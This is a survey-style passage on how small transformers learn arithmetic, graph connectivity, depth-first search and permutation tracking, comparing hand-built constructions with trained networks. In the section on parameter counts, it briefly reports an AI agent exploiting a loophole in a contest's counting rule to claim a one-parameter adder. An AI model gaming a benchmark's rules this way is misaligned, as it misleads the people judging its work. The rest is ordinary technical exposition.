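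Another hand-set adder, described in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, has 36 parameters and uses no carries. It treats the entire sum as one number. Its attention to the start, plus and equals signs falls tenfold with each step away from them, which gives every digit its place value. The network adds up the digits times their place values, subtracts the part of the answer already written, and writes the largest digit that fits into what remains. For $57 + 68$, it would compute 125, write 1, leaving 25, and then write 2, leaving 5. This requires 64-bit arithmetic because ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven decimal digits. The designer doubts that training could find these weights, partly because the very large scores would make training unstable.

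### What the trained adders do

Zarechnev's trained network has one layer, one head and a feed-forward part with two hidden units. It also reads and writes numbers with the units digit first. Its codes for the ten digits lie on an arc of a circle, about 7.7 degrees apart. The head's queries and keys use only position, while its values contain the digits. The attention map is therefore the same for every pair of numbers, so the network must handle carries outside the attention map. A version with one hidden unit got only 60% of tokens right, which suggests that handling carries requires two hidden units.

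How the network computes a carry is less clear. Zarechnev first describes *carry lookahead*, in which the network predicts the carry from the input digits alone, but later reports that the 57-parameter version uses the digits it has already written. An intervention could distinguish the two. For $15 + 14$, the network should write 9 for the units and then 2 for the tens. Suppose we replace the 9 with a 0 before it continues. A network that uses its earlier output as in the scheme above would calculate $5 + 4 - 0 = 9$, infer a carry and write 3, while one that uses only the input digits would still write 2.

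The training data also had to include extra examples with many carries, because long chains of carries are very rare in random sums. A column passes along a carry that it didn't start only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Zarechnev began with 80% carry-heavy examples and gradually phased them out. Training an earlier 74-parameter version this way worked for all three seeds, whereas a similar network trained with a weaker version of the method had succeeded for only about one seed in ten.

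The rarity of long chains also makes the contest's 99% threshold a weak test of whether a network has learned the algorithm. A network that lost every carry passing through three or more such columns would get only about 0.3% of random sums wrong. It would qualify without having learned addition, even if it also failed all ten special cases in the test. The leading entries' perfect scores are better evidence, but most of that evidence comes from the special cases because so few random sums contain long chains.

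*Understanding Addition in Transformers* analysed a trained one-layer network in more detail. The network split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different algorithms for different digit positions. The hand-set scheme above applies one rule to every column, so a trained network can follow the same general plan but implement it differently.

### Why parameter counts do not compare mechanisms

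The difference between 5 and 57 parameters cannot be attributed simply to having to learn the solution, because the ratio depends on which hand-set network is used for comparison. Zarechnev compares the 57-parameter trained network with hand-set networks of 36 to 40 parameters and concludes that it needs about 1.4 times as many. The same trained network needs more than 11 times as many as Ganesan's 5-parameter network.

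The counts also depend on what the rules leave out. AdderBoard counts tied weights once and does not count fixed position codes. The designer of the 36-parameter adder notes that counting every nonzero matrix entry would bring its total to 95. A parallel contest run by the investment firm Paradigm also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants, according to its *About the Addition Competition*. Including the ten frozen numbers in Zarechnev's network would bring its total to 67. Ganesan's agent later exploited a rule that did not count constants. It moved four of its network's five weights into the program as constants and reported a one-parameter adder. Ganesan then tightened the rule, and the count went back to five.

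Even under fixed rules, an adder with fewer parameters may use a different mechanism rather than a simpler version of the same one. The 36-parameter adder works with whole numbers, while Ganesan's works with single digits and carries. A trained adder can also resemble a hand-set one without training having rediscovered the design. Zarechnev took the rotation between queries and keys from a hand-set adder and built it into the architecture before training, so the optimiser only had to find the angle.

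## Graph connectivity: how training data select the algorithm

On parity, the shape of the loss keeps training away from the hand-built solution, but on graph connectivity the outcome depends on the training examples. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found that a small transformer learns the correct algorithm from some training graphs and a shortcut based on counting edges from others. They could predict which graphs would lead to the shortcut because they had proved exactly how long a path the network can follow.

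### The task and a simplified transformer

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges joins them. The input is the *adjacency matrix* $A$, which has a row and a column for each of the $n$ nodes. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Each row is one token. The network must give a pair of nodes a positive score exactly when they are connected, and it solves a graph only if it gets every pair right.

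Powers of $A$ solve the task. The entry of $A^k$ for nodes $i$ and $j$ counts the walks of $k$ steps between them, where a step may stay in place because $A$ has ones on its diagonal. So the entry is positive exactly when the nodes are at most $k$ edges apart.

For their proofs, Ye and colleagues use a *disentangled transformer*, in which each layer appends its output to the vectors it received instead of adding to them. Nothing gets overwritten, but the vectors double in length with every layer. The network starts with $h_0 = [I, A]$, the identity matrix next to the adjacency matrix, and layer $\ell$ computes

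$$h_\ell = \Big[\,h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac1n\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{\ell-1}W_\ell h_{\ell-1}^\top\big)\,h_{\ell-1}\Big].$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_\ell$ replaces the query and key matrices and is the only part that training changes. The network has no softmax or feed-forward part, and the value vectors are the rows of $h_{\ell-1}$. Finally, the network cuts $h_L$ into $n \times n$ blocks and adds them up to get the scores.

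The construction sets every $W_\ell$ to the identity matrix.

### One layer on a four-node path

On the path 1–2–3–4 with identity weights, the attention scores are $h_0h_0^\top = I + A^2$, and node 1's scores for the four nodes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its score for node 3 is 1 because both nodes have node 2 as a neighbour. Node 1 then receives node 3's row, which lists node 4 as a neighbour. Of the three hops from 1 to 4, the first is in node 1's query, the second is in node 3's key, and the third is in node 3's value vector.

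The full output is $I + A + \frac14(I + A + A^2 + A^3)$. For node 1 it is as follows.

| Scores of node 1 with | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the input, $I + A$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From the layer, $\frac14(I + A + A^2 + A^3)$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

All four totals are positive, so the answer is right. If the path had a fifth node, four hops from node 1, its score would be zero and the network would wrongly classify the two nodes as not connected.

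A second layer starts from vectors that already contain $A^3$ and again multiplies three of them together, which gives $A^9$. Each layer therefore triples the reach, whereas a layer of pointer doubling only doubles it, because its keys identify a position and add no distance.

### The limit of $3^L$

Ye and colleagues define the *diameter* of a graph as the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. With identity weights, $L$ layers solve every graph with a diameter of at most $3^L$. They also prove that with any non-negative weights, an $L$-layer network gets some graph of diameter $3^L+1$ wrong.

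The proof considers two cases. In the first, some layer gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes on some graph. Since nothing in the network is negative, no later step can cancel this error. The error depends on at most $4\cdot 3^{L-1}$ nodes, so one can keep those nodes and arrange $3^L+2$ others in a separate chain. The resulting graph has diameter $3^L+1$, and the network still makes the error. In the second case, the network never gives a positive score to unconnected nodes. A head can then combine information from two nodes only through a node that both have reached, so the reach at most triples per layer. The ends of a path of length $3^L+1$ therefore get a score of zero.

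The proof of the first case needs $\frac73\cdot 3^L+2$ nodes, or 23 for two layers. The theorem does not settle whether negative weights, which would allow cancellation, could extend the reach, but the limit held in experiments that allowed them. Two-layer disentangled models trained on random 24-node graphs were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 edges apart. Three-layer models trained on random 64-node graphs reached that accuracy up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable at longer distances. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to 9 edges.

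### Accurate on random graphs, wrong on two chains

The standard transformers had two layers with one head each, vectors of length 512, feed-forward parts and layer normalisation. They used ReLU attention divided by $n$ instead of the usual softmax. Ye and colleagues trained them on a billion random graphs, using each graph only once. Each graph had 20 nodes, and each pair of nodes had an edge with probability 0.08.

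On new random graphs of the same kind, the models got almost every graph entirely right. Their accuracy was close to zero on two out-of-distribution tests. One used two separate chains of ten nodes, and the other used two separate *cliques* of ten nodes, groups in which every node has an edge to every other.

The models were large enough for these graphs. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart, which is exactly the limit for two layers, and all nodes in a clique are one edge apart. The identity construction would solve both tests, so the models must have learned a different algorithm.

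### An edge-following part and a degree-counting part

The names of the nodes are arbitrary, so relabelling them should only relabel the answer. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer with non-negative weights has this symmetry, each $n\times n$ block of $W_\ell$ has the form

$$aI + bJ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of all ones. For one layer and eight nodes, this reduces 256 weights to eight numbers. Models trained from random weights, without any such restriction, came close to this form.

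The two terms do different things. The $I$ terms compare the nodes' lists of neighbours entry by entry, as the construction does, so they only link nodes that share a neighbour or have an edge. The $J$ terms add up each list first and multiply the totals. Applied to the adjacency matrix, this gives

$$(AJA)_{ij} = d_i\,d_j,$$

where $d_i$ is the *degree* of node $i$, the number of its edges plus one for the node itself. In a random graph, nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large component, so a high product is a good sign that two nodes are connected.

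In a graph of two separate triangles, every node has degree 3, counting self-loops. The edge-following term $A^2$ scores a pair of nodes 3 if they are in the same triangle and 0 if they are not, but the degree term scores every pair 9. In a graph of two separate ten-node cliques, the degree term scores every pair 100, so a network that relies on it treats the cliques as one component.

Another theorem rules out alternatives to the construction, which an existence proof cannot do. If a non-negative network treats all nodes alike and solves every graph up to the limit, then the symmetric part of each $W_\ell$ contains only $I$ terms, ignoring weights that don't affect the output. The size of these terms can vary, so training need not find identity weights exactly, but the network must compute a weighted sum of powers of $A$. Measuring how much of the trained weights lies in the $I$ terms is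 therefore a meaningful test of mechanism, at least in the disentangled model.

### Why long paths reward counting

The loss shows what pushes the degree part up or down. Let $p_{ij}$ be the network's predicted probability that nodes $i$ and $j$ are connected, and let $D_{ij}$ be the amount by which the pair's score rises when the degree part grows slightly. With the loss used in the proof, growth of the degree part changes the loss at a rate proportional to

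$$\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{\text{not connected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected}} \frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\,D_{ij}\Bigg].$$

The first sum penalises linking separate components. The second rewards raising the scores of connected pairs, and it depends heavily on how well the network already recognises them. The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 9 for a pair with a predicted probability of 0.1, but about 0.01 for one at 0.99.

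This explains why training has two phases. At first the network recognises hardly any connected pairs, so the reward is large and both parts grow. Once it has learned the easy pairs, their reward nearly vanishes and the penalty starts to matter. In a one-layer model trained on random eight-node graphs, the first phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the edge-following part kept growing and the degree part shrank.

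Pairs beyond the limit disturb the second phase. Edge-following gives them a score of zero however long training lasts, so the reward for raising their scores stays high, and only the degree part can raise them. With many such pairs in the training set, the model keeps using the shortcut.

The simplest version of this result covers long connected graphs, where linking every pair of nodes is always correct. Such graphs must have been rare in the main experiment, since a random graph with 20 nodes and edge probability 0.08 has about four isolated nodes on average. Distant pairs within one component of a disconnected graph also add to the reward, but there the penalty counteracts it. The theorem on the outcome of training shows that the degree part ends at zero if the penalty outweighs the reward where training stops, but it doesn't show how many long graphs are needed for the reward to outweigh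 the penalty.

### Removing the graphs beyond the limit

The theory suggests fixing this by leaving out every training graph with a diameter above $3^L$. When Ye and colleagues did this for the one-layer model, the edge-following part rose to nearly 100% of the weights, measured by squared size, and the degree part stayed small throughout training.

Models performed best when trained on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the limit for one layer. Models trained on easier graphs, with a diameter of at most 2, did worse. They solved the shorter of two chain tests but failed the longer one. When the training data also included graphs of diameter 4, models did poorly on both tests.

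The failure at diameter 2 probably occurs because a one-layer network can reach two hops without comparing neighbour lists. It can attend to direct neighbours and copy their lists, which needs only $A^2$. Graphs with a diameter of 2 therefore provide little training signal for the third hop.

The remedy doesn't have to be perfect. Ye and colleagues mixed different proportions of long graphs back into the training data and found that the model still solved the two-chain test perfectly as long as the edge-following part made up more than about 90% of the weights. The theory would not have predicted this threshold. In a strictly non-negative network, even a tiny degree part gives every pair a positive score, since every node has a degree of at least 1. The trained models must have compensated for the degree part, perhaps with negative weights.

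The same restriction worked for standard transformers. Two-layer models trained only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9 generalised to the two ten-node chains and also did better on the two cliques. The evidence for the mechanism is less direct in these models, because Ye and colleagues split only the disentangled models' weights into the two parts. For the standard models, they showed that the accuracy limit, the symmetry under relabelling and the response to the training data match the theory's predictions.

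Training graphs beyond a model's limit cannot explain every failure. Ye and colleagues also trained standard models with more layers on the unrestricted random graphs, and these failed too. A three-layer model has a limit of 27 edges, and two nodes in a 20-node graph can be at most 19 edges apart, so no training graph exceeded these models' limits. Ye and colleagues conclude that the training data must also include graphs at the model's limit, which is impossible with 20 nodes and three layers. But the tests these models failed required only nine hops, so it remains unclear why they did not learn at least that much.

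Disconnected graphs help in this setting because they penalise the degree part, but they were an obstacle in a related task. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy, 2025) studies models that have to learn a single directed graph from training examples instead of reading it in the input. Transformers learned to infer connections in grid-like graphs, especially low-dimensional ones, but struggled when a graph had many separate components. The model can give each node in a grid coordinates and compare them, but unrelated components have no such pattern.

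### Why the exact number mattered

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, had already shown that transformers can solve connectivity with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Their construction repeatedly doubles the path length it can check, and needs $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 18$ layers for $n$ nodes. This means 28 layers are enough for 20 nodes and 32 layers are enough for 128, but the formula gives no guarantee for a two-layer network.

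This result is more general in that it covers directed graphs, and one set of weights works for graphs of any size if the network repeats its middle layers often enough. But Ye and colleagues could not have used it to decide which graphs to remove. The bound shows only that the reach grows exponentially with depth, so it does not determine whether a two-layer network can follow 4, 9 or 20 hops, and the experiments show that a cut-off above or below the true value does worse.

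The choice of diameter for the bound matters, as well as the bound's precision. Diameter varies from graph to graph, so it can be used to sort the training graphs. A limit on the number of nodes could not separate them, because all the training graphs in the main experiment have 20 nodes.

The number 3 is specific to this set-up, in which every token starts with the node's full list of neighbours. A network that reads a graph as a list of edges would first have to gather each node's neighbours, so the exact limit would be different. Anyone using the method on another task would need a new proof or, failing that, experiments with different cut-offs.

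### How unresolved graphs shift the weights

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, calculate what Ye and colleagues left open, namely how far graphs that the network cannot resolve push it away from the algorithm. Their model is simpler. It is a *looped* transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, with linear attention and with each row rescaled to sum to one. Instead of $A$, the input is a matrix $P$ that spreads each node's value over itself and its neighbours. From a suitable symmetric start, training changes only one number that matters, the ratio $\gamma$. After $t$ loops the output is

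$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\big(P^{3^t} - E\big),$$

where every entry of $E$ is $1/N$ for $N$ nodes. The reach triples with each loop, as before. The matrix $E$ takes the place of the degree part, since rows that all sum to one leave no degrees to count, and it treats all nodes as equally connected.

Yang and colleagues prove that after training with $K$ loops, the graph-dependent term has the weight

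$$\gamma^{(3^K-1)/2} = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\delta_K}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average number of components beyond the first, and $\delta_K$ is the average squared error remaining after $3^K$ steps of spreading. With two components per graph ($\kappa = 1$) and $\delta_K = 0.25$, the weight is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. The model has no threshold, because any unresolved structure moves some weight to the uniform part and disconnected graphs move weight back.

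A small bias of this kind does more damage if the network runs for more loops than it did in training. Suppose training with one loop gives $\gamma = 0.8$. The graph-dependent term then has a weight of $0.8^4 = 0.41$ after two loops and only $0.8^{13} = 0.055$ after three. The first extra loops help the network follow longer paths, but later ones create false connections. A model trained with three loops on paths of four nodes recovered paths of 16 nodes perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more.

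Training with more loops reduces the remaining error, but it can also make the solution harder to reach. At a starting ratio of about 0.96, the graph-dependent term has an initial weight of 0.20 with four loops and less than a millionth with six, so with six loops there is almost no gradient to learn from. In the experiments, models with up to four loops reached the optimum from this start. Those with six and eight loops stayed near their initial loss, a problem that was solved by starting with a ratio closer to 1.

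### Learning to search a graph step by step

In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient descent can train a two-layer transformer to search a graph. The model reads a list of directed edges, a target and a starting node, then writes out a *depth-first search* one node at a time instead of reporting connectivity all at once. At each step, the search follows an edge from the current node to an unvisited node, called a child. If there is none, it returns to the node from which it first reached the current one.

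The first layer of their construction copies the previous token, as in an induction head, so that the position of each edge's end node also stores the edge's start node. The second layer has two heads that score the possible next moves. The forward head adds one point to each child of the current node and subtracts one from every node already visited. The backtracking head adds a smaller amount to the node the search came from. Negative totals count as zero.

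Suppose node R has edges to X and Y, and the search has gone from R to X. X has no children, so the only vote is the weak one for R, and the search returns there. X and Y then both get votes as children of R, but X's vote is cancelled because it has already been visited, so the search moves to Y. A single layer could not do this efficiently. On graphs with many edges, the product of its number of heads, vector length and precision would have to grow with the square of the number of nodes $N$, compared with $N\log N$ for two layers.

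The theorem on training states that the second layer learns the right votes and that its error then goes to zero on every graph with $N$ nodes, although all the training graphs have the same shape. A computer has checked the proofs in Lean. The assumptions are restrictive:

- The first layer is fixed, and so are the value and output matrices of the second. Training changes only where the second layer's two heads attend.
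- The training data consist of one small graph under all possible relabellings of its nodes, with one search path.
- Training takes infinitely small steps from special starting weights.

The starting weights matter because the gradient is discontinuous at the most obvious choice, where all entries are equal. With these weights, the backtracking head would never become active in exact arithmetic under one common convention for the slope of ReLU at zero. In practice, rounding errors are enough to activate it, but its path during training then depends on those errors. Ma and Sojoudi avoid this by making some entries slightly smaller than the rest at the start.

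A model with 16 nodes was tested on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs and eventually chose a valid move in all of them. The last states it learned were those in which the current node has an edge back to the node the search came from, because both heads then favor going back.

Relabelling gives the trained matrices the same form as in the connectivity model, with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Here, though, the uniform part is necessary rather than a shortcut, because the forward head has to subtract visited nodes whatever the current node is, and so must attend to all of them equally. Determining whether a uniform component is a heuristic therefore requires knowing its role in the construction.

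The training signal also differs. The search model receives the correct next node at every step, and each step needs only local lookups, so no example requires more than two layers can compute. The connectivity models receive only the final answer, even for pairs whose connectivity they cannot compute. Ma and Sojoudi's proof mostly rules out a competing shortcut, but it does not show what their network would learn if it had to give the final answer without writing out the search.

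## Composing permutations: telling two constructions apart

A trained model that partly resembles one construction may resemble another more closely. Tracking shuffled objects is a good task for checking this, because it has several known solutions, and each moves information through a network's layers differently. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) worked out the predictions of four such solutions and tested trained models against all of them.

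### Shuffling three objects

The input is a list of shuffles, and the model must report the order of the objects after each one. We can write a shuffle of three objects as three digits, which give the new places of the objects now in first, second and third place. So 213 swaps the first two objects, and 231 moves the first two objects one place to the right and the last one to the front. The table shows the order after each of four shuffles, starting from A B C.

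| Position in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 213 | 132 | 213 | 231 |
| Order afterwards | B A C | B C A | C B A | A C B |
| Last two shuffles combined | 213 | 312 | 231 | 321 |
| Last four shuffles combined | 213 | 312 | 321 | 132 |
| Parity so far | odd | even | odd | odd |

A shuffle is a *permutation*, and the single permutation with the same effect as several in a row is their *product*. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to make and even otherwise. $S_3$ denotes the six permutations of three objects, and $S_5$ denotes the 120 permutations of five. The order of the shuffles matters, so a network can't find the product by counting how often each shuffle occurs. For example, 213 followed by 132 turns A B C into B C A, but 132 followed by 213 turns it into C A B.

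The obvious method updates the order after every shuffle. Each order depends on the one before, so a transformer that does one update per layer needs about 100 layers for 100 shuffles. A much shallower method combines neighbouring shuffles first. After one layer, each position holds the product of the last two shuffles. In the next layer, position 4 combines the product from position 2, 312, with its own, 321, to get 132, or A C B. After layer $\ell$, each position holds the product of the last $2^\ell$ shuffles, so seven layers are enough for 100.

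Pointer doubling saves layers in the same way, but its input determines where each position reads. In this construction, position $t$ always reads from position $t - 2^{\ell-1}$ in layer $\ell$, so the attention maps are the same for every list of a given length.

### Shortcuts for automata

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that this idea works for every *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them by the rule $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$, where $\sigma_t$ is the input at step $t$. Each input acts as a function from states to states, and the transformer composes these functions instead of tracking the states. For $T$ inputs, the number of layers is proportional to $\log T$, the size of the vectors to the number of states, and the size of the feed-forward parts to the square of the number of states.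 Liu and colleagues call any solution of reasonable width whose depth grows more slowly than $T$ a *shortcut*.

Some automata, including $S_3$, have shortcuts of fixed depth. Let $r$ be the rotation 231 and $s$ the swap 213. Every permutation of three objects consists of zero, one or two rotations followed by at most one swap, and a rotation that comes after an odd number of swaps counts as $-1$. The network can find the parity of the swaps before each position, add up the rotations with the right signs, and take the result modulo 3. The four shuffles in the table are $s$, $rs$, $s$ and $r$. Their rotations add up to $0 - 1 + 0 - 1 = -2$, which is 1 modulo 3, and the number of swaps is three, which is odd, so the product is $rs$, or 132 again. Both steps are sums over earlier positions, so their depth does not depend on the length of the list.

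Liu and colleagues extend this to all *solvable* automata, using a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes that breaks them down into counters and memory cells. Permutations of five objects are not solvable, and no transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can track them at every length unless the circuit classes $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are equal. *The Lagrangian Brain* (November 2026) still states the result with this condition. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state-tracking problems into finer classes, the first of which only requires the network to retrieve something that never changes.

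Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with 100 inputs per sequence. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy at some depth, so training found solutions with far fewer layers than steps. But the depth needed did not follow the theory. Models needed ten layers to pass 99% on the even permutations of four objects, which have a fixed-depth shortcut, but reached 100% with seven layers on the even permutations of five objects, which have no known fixed-depth shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger set may be easier because its labels contain more information.

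They did not claim that the trained models used their constructions. They compared attention maps for one simple automaton, a walker on a line with a wall at each end. Some heads attended evenly to all earlier moves, as a head that adds them up would, and others attended to the last time the walker had reached a wall, as in the hand-built solution. The models' failures also suggested counting, since accuracy on parity fell when a string had an unusual number of 1s, as one would expect if the network counts the 1s and has learned which counts are odd.

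### Four algorithms and their signatures

Li and colleagues started from four algorithms. The *sequential* algorithm takes one step per layer. The *parallel* algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, as the signed count for $S_3$ does. The *associative* algorithm combines products in a tree. The *parity-associative* algorithm first computes the parity of every state in a few early layers, then computes the rest of the answer in a tree.

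For each one, they derived the expected results of linear probes and a form of activation patching. The patching experiment uses two lists that differ only in their first shuffle. The experimenters run the network on the second list, but after a chosen layer they replace the vectors at positions 1 to $t$ with those from its run on the first list. They then measure how far the prediction for the final position moves towards the first list's answer, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete shift).

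Suppose the network uses the associative algorithm on eight shuffles. Before the first layer, restoring position 1 is enough. After one layer, the final answer depends on the first shuffle only through the product at position 2, after two layers only through position 4, and after three only through position 8. The stretch the experimenters must restore therefore doubles with each layer, whereas in the sequential algorithm it would grow by one position per layer.

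The parity-associative algorithm gives the same pattern as the associative algorithm when the two lists' answers have the same parity. When the parities differ, the last position already holds the wrong parity after the early layers, so restoring the earlier positions corrects everything except the parity.

| Algorithm | Stretch to restore | Longest list whose final state a probe can read | Parity probe |
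|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | Grows by one shuffle per layer | Improves with the state probe, if it works at all |
| Parallel | Whole list after a fixed number of layers | Any length after a fixed number of layers | Works at any length after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer | Improves with the state probe, if it works at all |
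| Parity-associative | Doubles with each layer, but whole list for the parity | Doubles with each layer | Works at any length from an early layer |

### Which algorithms the models learned

Li and colleagues generated a million lists of 100 shuffles for each of $S_3$ and $S_5$, and used 90% of them for training. In most experiments, they started from Pythia-160M, a pretrained 12-layer language model, and trained it further to give the correct state after every shuffle.

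On both $S_3$ and $S_5$, some of the resulting models had the signature of the associative algorithm and others had the signature of the parity-associative algorithm. Probing and patching always gave the same classification for a given model. Both signatures appeared even among runs that differed only in the order of the training data. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm.

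In the parity-associative models, the probes could read parity from early layers. For $S_3$, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct state a probability of one third, as expected when parity has ruled out three of the six orders. When patching restored only part of the answer, these models gave states of the wrong parity, as predicted. In the associative models, a linear probe could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. This can happen even in a network that always answers correctly, because a linear probe works only if a flat boundary separates the odd states from the even ones.

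The internal vectors of the parity-associative models for $S_3$ formed a triangular prism. One direction separated odd from even states, and the other two divided the states into three pairs, each with one odd and one even state. The pairings varied from model to model. In one such model for $S_5$, the vectors were arranged less regularly, in four clusters that depended on where the first object had ended up.

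Oddly, the $S_3$ models finished with a tree. Once a network has computed the parity at every position, it needs only the signed sum of rotations, which does not require more layers for longer lists. The parity-associative models thus seem to have learned only the first half of the parallel construction.

The groups also differed on longer lists. Both were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then got sharply worse. In associative models, accuracy on states and on parity fell below 98% at the same length. Parity-associative models stayed accurate on parity at longer lengths than on states, and they tended to generalise less well.

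### Parity heads and tree-shaped attention

In this task, the attention maps did help tell the algorithms apart. The parity-associative models had early heads that attended almost exclusively to odd shuffles. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of list lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd shuffles than to even ones.

| Model | Three highest head scores |
|---|---|
| $S_3$, parity-associative | 90.1%, 86.4%, 67.1% |
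| $S_3$, associative | 3.3%, 3.0%, 2.0% |
| $S_5$, parity-associative | 83.6%, 80.6%, 50.3% |
| $S_5$, associative | 5.9%, 3.8%, 3.2% |

These scores alone could not rule out an early parity calculation in the associative models. A head with uniform attention could count odd shuffles just as well if its value vectors marked them. The probes are better evidence because they detected no early parity in those models.

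In the later layers of an associative model, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree, with successive layers reading from positions further apart. Li and colleagues drew only links with a weight above 0.95, for three example lists. Some of these links were redundant or crossed. The researchers suspect that several trees overlap, because the network has to compute the state at every position.

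### What steered the choice

A model's accuracy early in training indicated which algorithm it would end up using. Associative models improved on states and parity together, while parity-associative models learned parity for all 100 shuffles before they began to learn the states. Li and colleagues could therefore classify many more models after 10,000 steps by their accuracy at different lengths. They did not run the full set of probes and patches on every model, so the proportions below are based on behaviour.

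Which algorithm a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly at all on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

Li and colleagues could also push models either way with a preliminary task:

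- Training first on parity alone led to the parity-associative algorithm, even in pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one.
- Training first to predict the next token in artificial documents, in which some permutations were much more common than others, always led to the associative algorithm in models that started from random weights.
- The same preliminary training on uniformly random permutations made no difference.

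Training on short lists first and gradually lengthening them did not reliably favour either algorithm. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. After training on lists of up to 25 shuffles, all five were perfect at that length, but only the associative models also worked on lists of 50.

### How well the signatures separate the algorithms

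The main strength of this design is that the rival algorithms predict clearly different results, with a stretch that doubles with each layer in one and grows by one in the other. If a model were compared with only one construction, the resemblance could always seem close enough. The groups also differed in ways that the patching experiment did not measure, such as the length at which parity failed.

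The test compared fewer plausible algorithms than the list of four suggests. A 12-layer network that takes one step per layer cannot track 100 shuffles, so the accurate models could not have been using the sequential algorithm. No parallel construction is known for $S_5$. The parity-associative algorithm is only partly specified, because Li and colleagues deliberately leave open how the network combines the part of the answer other than parity. They knew of no earlier proposal for this algorithm, so their results may have helped shape it.

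An algorithm outside the list could also have the same signature as one on it, and Li and colleagues call the signatures "necessary, but not sufficient". For example, a network that combined three neighbouring products per layer would also show exponential growth. It would need five layers for 100 shuffles instead of seven, but this difference is easy to miss in a trained network, where the growth is only roughly exponential.

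An interchange on the four shuffles in the table would test the associative algorithm more directly. After the first layer, position 2 should hold only the product 312. The shuffles 231 and 231 also have the product 312, so replacing position 2's vector with one from a list that starts with them should leave the final answer at A C B. A network that uses the first two shuffles separately would combine the old 213 at position 1 with the new 231 at position 2, and output A B C.

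Researchers have already had this kind of dispute about networks that multiply elements of a group, a set of reversible operations such as permutations. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) describes how some researchers attributed one algorithm to these networks and others later proposed a different one. The paper cites this as a reminder that even experts disagree about what a model has learned.

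### Models that stop at a partial answer

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found that some transformers learn a coarse feature such as parity and never get much further. The main models had four layers and were trained on lists of 100 random elements from various groups. One model, trained for five million updates on $S_4$, the permutations of four objects, tracked the exact state for only about nine shuffles. From position 17 onwards, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. In those cases, it chose the right state among the 12 with that parity only 8.28% of the time, close to the one in 12 expected from guessing.

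The coarse feature can be something other than parity. The even permutations of four objects all have the same parity, but they fall into three classes of four permutations each, and under composition these classes combine like numbers added modulo 3. A model trained on these permutations predicted the right class 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time.

In both cases the model learned as much as the inputs reveal when their order is ignored. Zhang and Li prove that, for lists of three or more, the classes contain exactly the information that a network can always recover without using the order. If each class has $f$ members and the inputs are uniformly random, the best possible accuracy $C_t$ of such a network after $t$ inputs satisfies

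$$0 \le C_t - \frac{1}{f} \le \Big(1-\frac{1}{f}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{t+3}{2^{t+1}}} .$$

After 17 inputs, the advantage over guessing within the class is already less than 0.009. The theory also predicts total failure on the even permutations of five objects, which all belong to a single class, and the transformers stayed at chance on them.

Depth may be one reason for these partial answers. With four layers, the associative algorithm can combine only 16 shuffles, too few to give the answer for most positions. Similarly, Ye and colleagues' connectivity models fell back on counting edges when trained on graphs that exceeded the models' capacity. But Zhang and Li leave the cause open.

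Their work offers another way to tell step-by-step tracking from a tree. Suppose a network records only where object A is. It can update this record one shuffle at a time, since an object in second place moves to third place under 132. But it cannot combine the records of two halves of a list. If the first half moves A to second place, the network needs a record of where the second half moves the object in second place, whereas the second half's record covers only the object that starts in first place. A network can combine the parities of two halves, since two odd halves, for example, always make an even whole. Zhang and Li prove that any summary a network can combine across arbitrary stretches must divide the states as parity does, into classes that form a group.

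Recurrent networks, which do update step by step, went through stages of both kinds. In all six successful runs on the even permutations of five objects, there was a stage in which they tracked the places of two objects but not the arrangement of the other three. Exchanging three to seven directions of the internal state between two runs at that stage transferred this information. Over the next 50 inputs, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions followed the two objects' places in the run that supplied the new values.

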